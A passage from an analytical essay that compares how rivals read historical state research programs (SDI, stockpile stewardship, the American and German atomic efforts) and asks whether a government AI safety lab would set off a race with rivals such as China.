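| **SDI** | Protection from missiles | Speeches, budgets and some tests | A shield would help an American first strike | Protested, relabeled old projects, planned cheap countermeasures | Right about what a working shield could do, but it was far from working |
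| **Stockpile stewardship** | Safe, reliable warheads and continued weapons expertise | The law, the laboratories and much of the science | It would help to improve weapons | India refused to sign the test ban, and China built similar facilities | Mostly wrong for decades, less so now |
| **American atomic research** | None, because it was secret | Missing papers, and spies' reports | The United States was building a bomb | The Soviet Union restarted its own research, slowly at first | Yes |
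| **German atomic research** | None, because it was secret | Scientists, uranium and heavy water | Germany might be ahead | Built a bomb and sabotaged the heavy water supply | No |

In these cases, rivals did not judge open programs more accurately than secret ones. They misjudged the most open program, while Flyorov was right about a secret one on thin evidence. Rivals could usually see a program's materials, budget or ambitions, but they had much less evidence of how well the work was going. Their worst errors, about Japan and Germany, were overestimates of progress. A safety lab could correct such an overestimate by publishing its failures, but only if rivals believed them and the lab was willing to look unsuccessful to the politicians who funded it.

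The table doesn't show how often state research programs alarm rivals, because it lists famous programs, and most of them are famous for having alarmed someone. Few people write histories of government laboratories that rivals noticed and ignored. Real World Computing, the Japanese program that followed the Fifth Generation, caused little alarm. Without many more cases like it, nobody can estimate the chance that a safety lab would set off a race.

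The relations between the countries also differed. Japan was an American ally and commercial competitor, whereas Germany was a wartime enemy. The United States and China fall somewhere between, since they trade heavily but have military plans for fighting each other. China may therefore react more strongly than the United States did to the Fifth Generation project, but probably less strongly than countries did in the atomic cases.

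A larger difference is that private companies now lead AI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that governments were far more involved in nuclear weapons, spaceflight and telecommunications when those were new. In 1942 it was unusual for leading physicists to stop publishing, but AI companies now keep results to themselves for commercial reasons, so an analyst could infer little from a gap in the journals. A state lab might also trail the companies, as the Fifth Generation project ended up out of step with the computer industry, and a rival that copied the lab would then be chasing the wrong competitor.
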